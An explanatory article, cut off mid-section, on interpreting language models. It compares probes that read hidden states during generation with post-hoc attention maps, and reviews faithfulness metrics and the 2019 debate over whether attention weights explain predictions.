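# Reading a Language Model During Generation Compared with Attention Maps Made Afterwards

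## What does a language model compute when it writes a word?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. People give these models contracts, medical records or photographs, ask questions about the material, and often want to know which part of it the answer came from. Two ways of finding out involve looking inside the network. One is to wait until the answer is finished and then draw a map of how much weight the network gave to each word of the source. The other is to have software read the network's internal numbers while it is still writing the answer and compute a signal from them, such as a warning that the source does not support the current sentence.

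Nearly all current language models build on the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The paper briefly remarks that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and shows a few examples of attention weights in an appendix. The original transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most chat models keep only the decoder. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this decoder-only version component by component.

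### Two bridges

Suppose a user gives a model a short document with the sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" and asks when the bridge opened. The model answers "1937". This is correct. Pedestrians first crossed on May 27, 1937, and cars followed a day later, according to the Library of Congress's *Opening Of The Golden Gate Bridge*. But the bridge is famous, and a model trained on a large part of the internet could well produce "1937" without the document, so the correct answer doesn't show whether the document played any part.

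If the document instead contains "The Tolven Strait Bridge opened in 1962", training cannot have supplied the date, because no such bridge exists. A model that answers "1962" either took it from the document or made a very lucky guess. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) uses the same method with an answer that is much harder to guess. In each test, Bayram hides "The secret passphrase is", followed by five random letters and digits, inside a long passage from old books, and then asks the model for the passphrase.

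### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At each step the network gives every entry a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is then a product:

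P(answer) = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt, first token) × …

"1937" may be one token or several, depending on the model's vocabulary, so explaining where the date came from involves only one or a few steps of this loop.

Inside a step, the network first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. In gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, that vector has 2,880 numbers. It then passes through 36 layers, each with two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

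after attention = before + attention output

after MLP = after attention + MLP output

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A hidden state is the stream's value for one token at one layer. In gpt-oss-120b, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 hidden states, or about 104 million numbers.

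To get the next token, the network multiplies the last token's hidden state after the final layer by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry. This gives the logits, one score for each entry. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, setting aside a rescaling step. As Ferrando and colleagues show, we can write the logit for "1937" as the sum of contributions from each attention head, each MLP block, and the original embedding.

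The MLP block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe one interpretation of these steps, a memory lookup in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second holds what to add when a pattern is present. Such weights could hold an association between the Golden Gate Bridge and 1937, learned in training, but not the date of the Tolven Strait Bridge, which enters the network at the document's tokens. In a standard transformer, only attention carries information from one token to another, so "1962" must pass through attention to reach the place where the model writes its answer. "1937" may arrive by attention, from the MLP blocks, or from both.

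An attention map doesn't show the MLP blocks, which make up most of the network. OpenAI lists 114.7 billion of gpt-oss-120b's 116.8 billion parameters under the MLP and 0.96 billion under attention. The model uses only about 5.1 billion parameters for any one token, so attention's share of the parameters in use is larger, but it is still less than a fifth.

### Attention, step by step

An attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To gather information for a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it might gather from. The values hold the information that the head carries to that token.

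Take the last token before the answer. The head computes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each available token, which gives one score per token, and divides every score by √d, where d is the length of a key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Finally the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

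softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The division keeps scores from growing as vectors get longer. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, the number of components in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where training barely changes the weights. In gpt-oss the keys have 64 components, so the model divides by √64, or 8.

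Softmax itself takes a minute with a calculator. Suppose that after the division the head has scores of 2 for "1937", 1 for "opened" and 0 for "bridge", and ignore all other tokens. Raise e to each score:

| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| opened | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| bridge | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The middle column sums to 11.11, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the weights. The head's output is then 0.67 times the value of "1937", plus 0.24 times the value of "opened", plus 0.09 times the value of "bridge".

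An attention weight is thus a share of a total, so it also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the document mentions 1937 a second time, again with a score of 2, the sum rises to 18.50 and each mention gets 0.40, although the query and key match as well as before. Some recent models also let part of the weight go to no token. Each head in gpt-oss has a learned number that adds an extra term to the sum, which *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes as a way to "skip". If that term were 7.39, the three tokens in the table would receive 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, for a total of 0.60.

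In a decoder, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The network enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. Its logits also determine the next token, which is why so many methods measure there.

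The 2017 transformer had eight heads per layer. The larger gpt-oss has 64 per layer, or 2,304 across its 36 layers, and each head produces its own set of weights. Each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others in its layer. Elhage and colleagues separate two parts of a head's work. The queries and keys determine which tokens it draws from, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and how it writes the result. The weight of 0.67 describes only the first part. It doesn't show the contents or length of the value vector of "1937", which is one reason a large weight can go with a small effect.

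### From weights to a map

For every token the model generates, each head produces one row of weights over the text so far. An attention map is a picture of these rows, with darker shading for larger weights. For the bridge question, the natural row to draw over the words of the document is the one computed when the model generates the first token of the date.

Each generated token has too many rows of attention weights for anyone to inspect, so people average them. In gpt-oss-120b, half the layers use full attention and the other half attend only to the last 128 tokens. With 1,000 tokens of text, that makes about 1.3 million weights for a single generated token.

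*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a study of questions whose answers draw on several documents, uses a typical method. It takes the attention weights for the first token of the answer and divides the prompt into spans: the instructions, the question, the answer options and each document. It averages the weights over the tokens in each span, then over heads, to get one number per layer and span. To get values for each head, it averages over layers 1 to 26 instead of over heads. That range leaves out layer 0, which the embeddings dominate, and the last few layers, which specialise in producing output. These choices are sensible, but a different range of layers would give different results.

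Averaging attention weights over a span hides the single word that matters. If "1937" has a weight of 0.67 in a 100-token document and the other 99 tokens have zero, the document's average is 0.0067. Averaging over layers can mix heads that could use the date with heads that had no access to it. For example, if the date is 600 tokens back in a gpt-oss prompt, the 1,152 heads in the short-range layers give it zero weight by construction.

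Averaging over heads probably does the most damage. Bayram counted the heads whose largest weight, at the point of answering, fell on the hidden passphrase sentence in more than a tenth of the tests. Across four models, they made up 4 to 9 per cent of all heads. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B had 47 out of 1,024. Even if those 47 put all their weight on the hidden sentence and the other 977 put none there, the average over all heads would be only 0.046. Yet the model may depend on these few heads. When Bayram switched off the 87 such heads in another model, OLMo-2, its score on the task fell from 1.00 to 0.00, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect.

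Which heads belong to the group is less certain. A stricter detection method agreed on only 47 per cent of the heads in OLMo-2 and 22 per cent in a third model, Qwen2.5. The heads do seem to be a small minority. *DySCO* (2026), which uses such "retrieval heads" to improve answers from long texts, puts them at under 5 per cent.

The same thing happens with images, where the tokens are small square patches. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) compared an ordinary image network with one they trained so that different heads concentrate on different regions. They measured how evenly the attention weights were spread, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even.

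| | Ordinary network | Network with specialised heads |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads, on average | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| After averaging the heads together | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Head by head, the two networks clearly differ. Going by the averaged maps, one could hardly tell them apart.

The textbook attention map is also incomplete for a growing class of models, however carefully one averages. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists published model designs up to September 22, 2026. The list is curated, not exhaustive, but 17 of its 27 designs from 2026 mix different kinds of attention or memory, compared with 9 of 25 from the previous two years. Some of these designs only alternate long-range and short-range attention, so they still have ordinary attention weights to plot. Others contain linear-attention or state-space layers, which compress the preceding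 text into a fixed-size memory and keep no separate entry for each past token. For certain layers of this kind, one can still calculate a coefficient for how much each earlier token contributed, but these coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not attention weights in the usual sense.

### Three distinctions

The other approach usually reads the hidden states, and its standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states, such as "the document does not support this claim". Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the hidden states carry information about the property.

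Probes used during generation and attention maps made afterwards differ in more than one way, and it helps to consider each difference separately.

One difference is when somebody reads the model. Reading during generation means computing a signal token by token, before the answer is complete, so that software could still stop the model before it writes a wrong date. Post-hoc analysis is any analysis done after the output is finished, including running the finished text through the model again.

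The two methods also differ in which signal they read. Attention weights show which positions in the text each head drew from. Hidden states contain information the layers have built up, whether it came from the document or from training. Either signal can be read during generation or afterwards. For example, software can monitor attention weights as the model writes, and a researcher can run a probe on an old transcript.

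The last is whether the evidence is observational or causal. Observational evidence comes from recording what the model did, and causal evidence from changing the input or something inside the network and seeing what happens to the output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) treats attention maps mainly as observational evidence, a source of hypotheses that still need testing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) makes a similar point about probes, which can find information in a hidden state without explaining how the model uses it.

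In the Golden Gate Bridge example, a dark patch over "1937" in the document is plausible, meaning it looks right to a reader. But the map may not be faithful to what happened, because the same patch could appear whether the answer came from the document or from training. To test this, someone could change the date in the document to 1941 and ask again. If the model answers "1941", its answer depends on the document, but if it still answers "1937", the date in the document did not decide the answer.

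## How can an explanation of a model's output be tested?

Changing 1937 to 1941 in the document tests one explanation of one answer. To compare methods of explanation, researchers need a numerical test they can repeat on thousands of answers. Most such tests also change the input. Researchers remove the words that an explanation marks as important, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. The test is therefore causal even when the explanation is observational, as an attention map is.

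### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is to people) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output). Earlier work had often confused the two. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case, because it has legal consequences.

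Asking people to rate an explanation measures only its plausibility, because anyone who could see that it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need it. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against scoring explanations by how well they match evidence that people have marked. Suppose the document about the Tolven Strait Bridge mentions that construction began in 1957, and the model wrongly gives 1957 as the opening date. A faithful map would highlight the construction date, but it would score badly against the evidence an annotator had marked for the right answer.

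Checking whether explanations make people better at a task doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better because nicer-looking explanations would go with correct answers, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

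Much of the research up to 2020, including the 2019 experiments on attention weights, looked for counterexamples, cases where a method explains an output wrongly or inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to have them, because an explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and won't match the model on some inputs. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs and not others. They left open how to measure the degree.

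### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. They build on earlier definitions by Mo Yu and colleagues. Both measures start from a rationale, the part of the input that an explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | whole input) − P(answer | input without the rationale)

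sufficiency = P(answer | whole input) − P(answer | rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. It also has low sufficiency, because the model does nearly as well from the rationale alone. "Sufficiency loss" is a clearer name for this second measure, because lower is better.

In an example with made-up numbers for the Tolven Strait Bridge, the model gives "1962" a probability of 0.90 with the whole document, 0.30 without the sentence about the opening, and 0.85 with that sentence alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and the sufficiency loss is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The sentence is nearly enough by itself, but it isn't the only source. Training cannot account for the 0.30 that remains without the sentence, so something else in the document must hint at the date, perhaps a mention of the fiftieth anniversary in 2012.

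DeYoung and colleagues used these measures to compare plausibility and faithfulness. They scored words by attention weight, by gradient (how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector) and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. Attention agreed best with the human-marked evidence on five of the seven datasets, but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. The gap was widest on a set of articles about clinical trials, where attention scored 0.506 for agreement with people, against 0.016 and 0.014 for the other two, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for random scores. However, the classifier was poor at that task, and DeYoung and colleagues note that weak models tend to produce weak rankings whatever the method.

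### Perturbation curves

An attention map gives every word a score, so somebody has to decide how many words count as the rationale. To avoid relying on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the drops in probability. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve.

Another test is to remove the whole prompt piece by piece. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this for generated text by replacing the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with those ranked most important, and recording the output's probability after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area under its curve is small.

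Suppose the bridge document has four sentences, one on the opening date, one on the anniversary and two on the paintwork. One explanation ranks them in that order and another in reverse.

| Sentences removed | Opening date first | Opening date last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Area under the curve | 0.20 | 0.77 |

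The single-rationale measures are points on these curves. The 0.30 in the middle column is the probability without the cited sentence, and the 0.85 in the right-hand column is the probability with only that sentence.

### Unnatural inputs

Deleting words produces text unlike the training data. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that a fall in probability may then come from the unusual input rather than the loss of an important word.

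In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this argument needs strengthening. For any particular trained model, they write, replacing the words clearly caused the fall. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and on kinds of input that training never included, the output also depends on accidents such as the random starting values of the weights. In their example, a model labels single words as positive or negative. If a tester replaces the word with a mask token (a placeholder), the input is always the same and never appeared in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's essentially arbitrary output for that one token.

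The way words are removed can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. Hase and colleagues removed random words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, in five ways. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when they set the word vectors to zero than when they used mask tokens. They then trained models on a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs with most of the words missing. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words.

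Retraining also changed the explanation scores. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best rationales from a random search scored 55.8 points for comprehensiveness in the ordinary models and only 31.6 in the retrained ones. Strange inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes a model's confidence to an extreme, so the ordinary models look easier to explain than they are. Few people who want to explain a large chat model can retrain it.

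A developer could also tamper with how a model handles these altered inputs, since ordinary users never see that behaviour. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes how to inflate both scores while preserving the model's predictions and explanations, by pushing confidence towards 1 when only the rationale is present and towards 0 when it is missing. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) keeps the model unchanged and searches directly for the explanation with the best score. The explanations it finds also do fairly well on four related measures that the search did not target, so a high score obtained this way isn't necessarily meaningless.

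### Redundant evidence

If the document gives the opening date twice, removing one mention may lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88. That sentence then has a comprehensiveness of 0.02, although it would be nearly sufficient by itself. If instead one sentence gives the year the ferry closed and another puts the bridge's opening a year later, removing either sentence ruins the answer, and neither is sufficient by itself. Both cases violate an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify, that the parts of an input contribute independently. One number per word cannot show whether either sentence is enough or both are needed.

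Knowledge from training can have the same effect as a second mention. If someone deletes the Golden Gate sentence, the model may still answer "1937". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls removal tests unreliable for large language models, partly because of such stored knowledge and partly because odd inputs can trigger unrelated behaviour such as a refusal. The low score is still correct as a measure of evidence use, because the answer did not depend on having that sentence in the document. But it does not show that the model ignored the sentence, since either the document or the training may have been enough on its own.

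### Unequal perturbation

Removing whole words treats a word with a score of 0.9 and one with 0.5 alike, provided both make the cut. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, blank out part of each word's vector instead. In their soft version of sufficiency, Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90 per cent of its vector. In soft comprehensiveness, Soft-NC, it loses about 90 per cent. (The N stands for "normalised", and higher is better for both.)

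Zhao and Aletras tested the measures by counting how often each one rated a real explanation above random scores. The soft measures did clearly better than the versions that remove whole words, but even the best, Soft-NC, succeeded only 53 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for its whole-word version. The figures for Soft-NS and its whole-word version were 46 and 35 per cent.

*ReAGent* (2024) extended the soft measures from classifiers to models that generate text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in these measures. In the version they examine, a word's score is the probability of keeping its vector, so the average score is the share of the text that is kept. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more text and gets a better Soft-NS for that reason alone.

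Their corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, give every method the same expected share, π. For each method they raise all m scores to a power α, chosen so that

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

This leaves the order of the words unchanged. Suppose one method scores four words 0.81, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01, and another scores them 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The original test keeps 22.5 per cent of the text for the first method and 35 per cent for the second. But the second method's scores are the square roots of the first's, so the two methods get identical results at any equal π.

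Huang and Chan measure the change in output with the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They divide by D₀, the distance when the whole input is blank:

Soft-NS = (D₀ − distance after keeping the important words) / D₀, or 0 if this is negative

Soft-NC = distance after removing the important words / D₀

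They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the correction rearranged the sufficiency ranking:

| Method | Expected words kept, original test | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS (area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
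| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Input × Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores fell from second of the eight methods to last, and raw attention rose from seventh to first. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with gradients. Value Zeroing blanks token representations and measures the effect. The other four named methods work backwards from the output to the input, mostly with gradients.

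Attention's win doesn't generalise. Averaged over five datasets, it ranked sixth of nine methods on π-Soft-NS with Llama and fourth with Mistral-7B, and the leading methods were close together. Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC with both models, but Huang and Chan had chosen how many layers it uses based on its results on these same measures. Equalising the perturbation removes one bias, but π-Soft-NC still needs cautious reading, because random scores beat every real method on it when Mistral was tested on short film-review sentences.

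### From labels to sentences

A classifier's probability for a label is easy to track because the set of labels is fixed, but a chat model may state the same fact in different words each time. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) adapt the tests to handle this variation. They take one sentence of a finished answer as the target and use an explanation to select the prompt sentences that supposedly led to it. Then they run the model with only those sentences, and again with only the others, and score how well each output preserves the target.

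Generative sufficiency is the survival score with only the selected sentences, and generative comprehensiveness is the score without them. High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the opposite of ERASER's convention. The faithfulness gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness. If the survival score is plain probability, the gap for the bridge sentence is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, which equals ERASER's comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency loss.

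Rezaee and colleagues score survival in three ways. A separate model can judge whether the new text entails the target sentence, or find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. The third method uses no new text. It computes the log-probability of the original sentence under the changed prompt, rescaled so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt 1. The choice of score affects even the bridge example. If the probability of "1962" with an empty prompt is 0.01, the log scale gives 0.99 for sufficiency and 0.76 for comprehensiveness, so the gap shrinks from 0.55 to 0.23.

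It matters in the experiments too. These are the gaps when Llama-3.1-8B wrote short biographies from lists of facts:

| How the explanation selects facts | Entailment | Similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words with the target | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, from outputs only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Small network trained for the purpose | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
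| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Simple word matching performs far better than the other methods on log-probability but worse than both LIME and the trained network on entailment. Rezaee and colleagues prefer entailment because the other scores are biased toward facts that reappear word for word.

Testing by entailment has its own problems. When the researchers removed the facts that the trained network had selected, the target still scored 0.512. They attribute such results to the model's ability to write plausible text from memory. The scoring may also contribute, because it discards the verdict "neutral" and forces a choice between entailment and contradiction, so a biography that merely leaves out a fact need not score near zero. The number of sentences removed also varies by method, a problem that Huang and Chan set out to correct.

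### Choosing what counts as removal

All these tests compare the model's output with its output on some other input, which the tester has to choose. For the Tolven Strait Bridge, a tester could delete the sentence, blank out its vectors, replace it with a sentence about paintwork or change 1962 to 1941. Deleting the sentence shows whether the answer depends on it, and changing the year shows whether the answer follows the date in the document. A model could fail one test and pass the other. For example, it could produce the Golden Gate date from its training when the document gives no date, but repeat a false date when the document supplies one.

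Hase and colleagues argue that a word is important only in comparison with whatever replaces it, so these tests cannot show how important a piece of evidence is in itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance, and requires that training covered the altered inputs. Other tests make the comparison less explicitly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on a reference input. Some methods always pass this test because of how they calculate the scores, so passing is no evidence that their explanations are faithful.

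How words are removed can change which method scores best, even when the words and the scores used are the same. Huang and Chan repeated their tests with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that blanking a word changed the information the attention heads passed on but not how much weight they gave each word. With Llama, Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC of the nine methods when attention could readjust, but came seventh when the weights were frozen.

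## Are attention weights explanations?

By 2019, researchers often printed an attention map next to a model's prediction and treated the darkest words as the reason for it. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether this practice was justified and concluded that it mostly was not. Several groups replied, and the debate still shapes how people regard attention maps. But nearly all the experiments in this debate used small classifiers that assign a label to a text, not models that write answers.

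The typical network in the dispute was a BiLSTM, short for bidirectional long short-term memory. It reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory, so the hidden state for each word also contains information about other words. A single attention layer on top gives each hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted states and passes the sum to a final layer, which predicts the label. Each text gets one row of weights, so drawing the map requires no averaging over heads or layers.

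Jain and Wallace trained such networks on ten English datasets. In seven, the model chooses between two labels, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether a hospital discharge summary is for a diabetic patient. In two, it answers questions about a text. In the last, it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For comparison, they also trained a much simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

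Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention were a faithful explanation, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction.

### Agreement with other measures

The other measures were gradients and leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is missing. For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention and by the other measure, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

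τ = (word pairs in the same order − word pairs in the opposite order) / all word pairs

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on the order of 70 per cent of the pairs. These are averages for some of the datasets, with a range where the result differed between labels:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simple network, gradients |
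|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Discharge summaries (anaemia) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Newsgroup posts (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The BiLSTM averages were 0.47 or lower on every dataset. The simple network did much better, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the BiLSTM mixing words together before attention weighs them.

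Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so disagreements about hundreds of unimportant words can lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, typically by 0.2 or more, except on the sentence pairs. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure the effect of changing a word, so one would expect them to be similar.

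### Different weights, same prediction

Next, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, keeping the trained network and its hidden states fixed. The network had given a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a heavy weight on "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed that probability by a median of just 0.006.

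They also searched deliberately for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost as it was:

maximise the distance between new and original weights, while the prediction changes by no more than ε

ε was 0.01 for the classifiers and 0.05 for question answering. The distance between two sets of weights is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. For the film review, the search found weights that were higher on "was" than on "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. Across the datasets, it often found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. A heavy weight on one word made such alternatives only slightly harder to find.

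The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the network judged a patient to be diabetic, shuffling the attention weights changed its prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in the patient summaries are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the network needs to give them enough weight.

### Switching off the weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently ran an easier test, asking only whether attention weights identify which hidden states matter, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. Their networks classified Yahoo questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating.

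One of Serrano and Smith's designs first weighs the words within each sentence and then the sentences. On the Yahoo questions, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for another sentence chosen at random. So the most heavily weighted sentence tended to matter more, but removing it usually left the label unchanged. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic. This is the same problem of redundant evidence, which would make any ranking look weak when the tester removes only one item.

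Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the label changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention usually required fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradient, which here means how sensitive the label decision is to each weight. They tested 16 networks that mix information between words or sentences before the final attention layer. In ten of them, the gradient ranking required fewer removals than attention for more than half the texts. In all 16, the texts for which the gradient ranking required fewer removals outnumbered those for which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Even with the better rankings, a large share of the text frequently had to be removed, which makes for an unwieldy explanation.

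In networks without any such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Attention was more readable in these networks, but they were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their results support this conclusion better than the stronger claim that attention is not explanation.

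### The objections

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replies to Jain and Wallace with experiments. It accepts their correlation results but rejects their argument from alternative weights.

One of their objections is that attention weights are "not a primitive". A trained component computes them, and it learned to do so together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and inserted weights that the network might never produce for any text. They also ran a fresh search for each text, which left them enormous freedom. In their two-label classifiers, the prediction depends on the weights only through a single sum:

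P(positive) = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₜsₜ)

Here α₁ to αₜ are the attention weights, s₁ to sₜ are the scores that the final layer gives to the hidden states, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose a three-word review has scores of −6, −4 and −5. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a weighted sum of −5, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The two maps put weight on entirely different words, but the probability is 0.007 either way. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight, so many different sets of weights can give the same probability.

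Their other main objection is that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". If several accounts of a prediction are possible, finding a second one doesn't make the first false.

The objection about detached weights is a strong one against Jain and Wallace's conclusion that different weights can explain an output equally well, because the network would never produce those weights. But the experiment still shows that the output hardly depended on where the weights fell, which makes the map less useful for finding out why the network called a review negative.

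### The reply

Jain replied to the blog post with one of his own, which he and Wiegreffe summarise in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), a joint talk looking back on the dispute. He agreed that researchers should study the attention component rather than individual heatmaps, but asked why they then show heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention identifies the one the model used. He saw no reason to expect the weight on a hidden state to indicate much about the word at that position, because the network has by then mixed in so much information from other words.

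Jain and Wallace also revised their paper after the online exchange. They accept in the revised version that the attention component might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that more than one plausible explanation may exist. They maintain that the model should highlight all of the plausible explanations if there are several.

Suppose the document about the Tolven Strait Bridge gives the opening date twice and the map highlights only one mention. Wiegreffe and Pinter could fairly call the map an explanation. But deleting that mention wouldn't change the answer, because the document still gives the date elsewhere. Jain and Wallace's requirement suits a reader who wants to predict the effect of a deletion.

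### Four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for deciding when attention can serve as an explanation and ran them on six of the two-label datasets.

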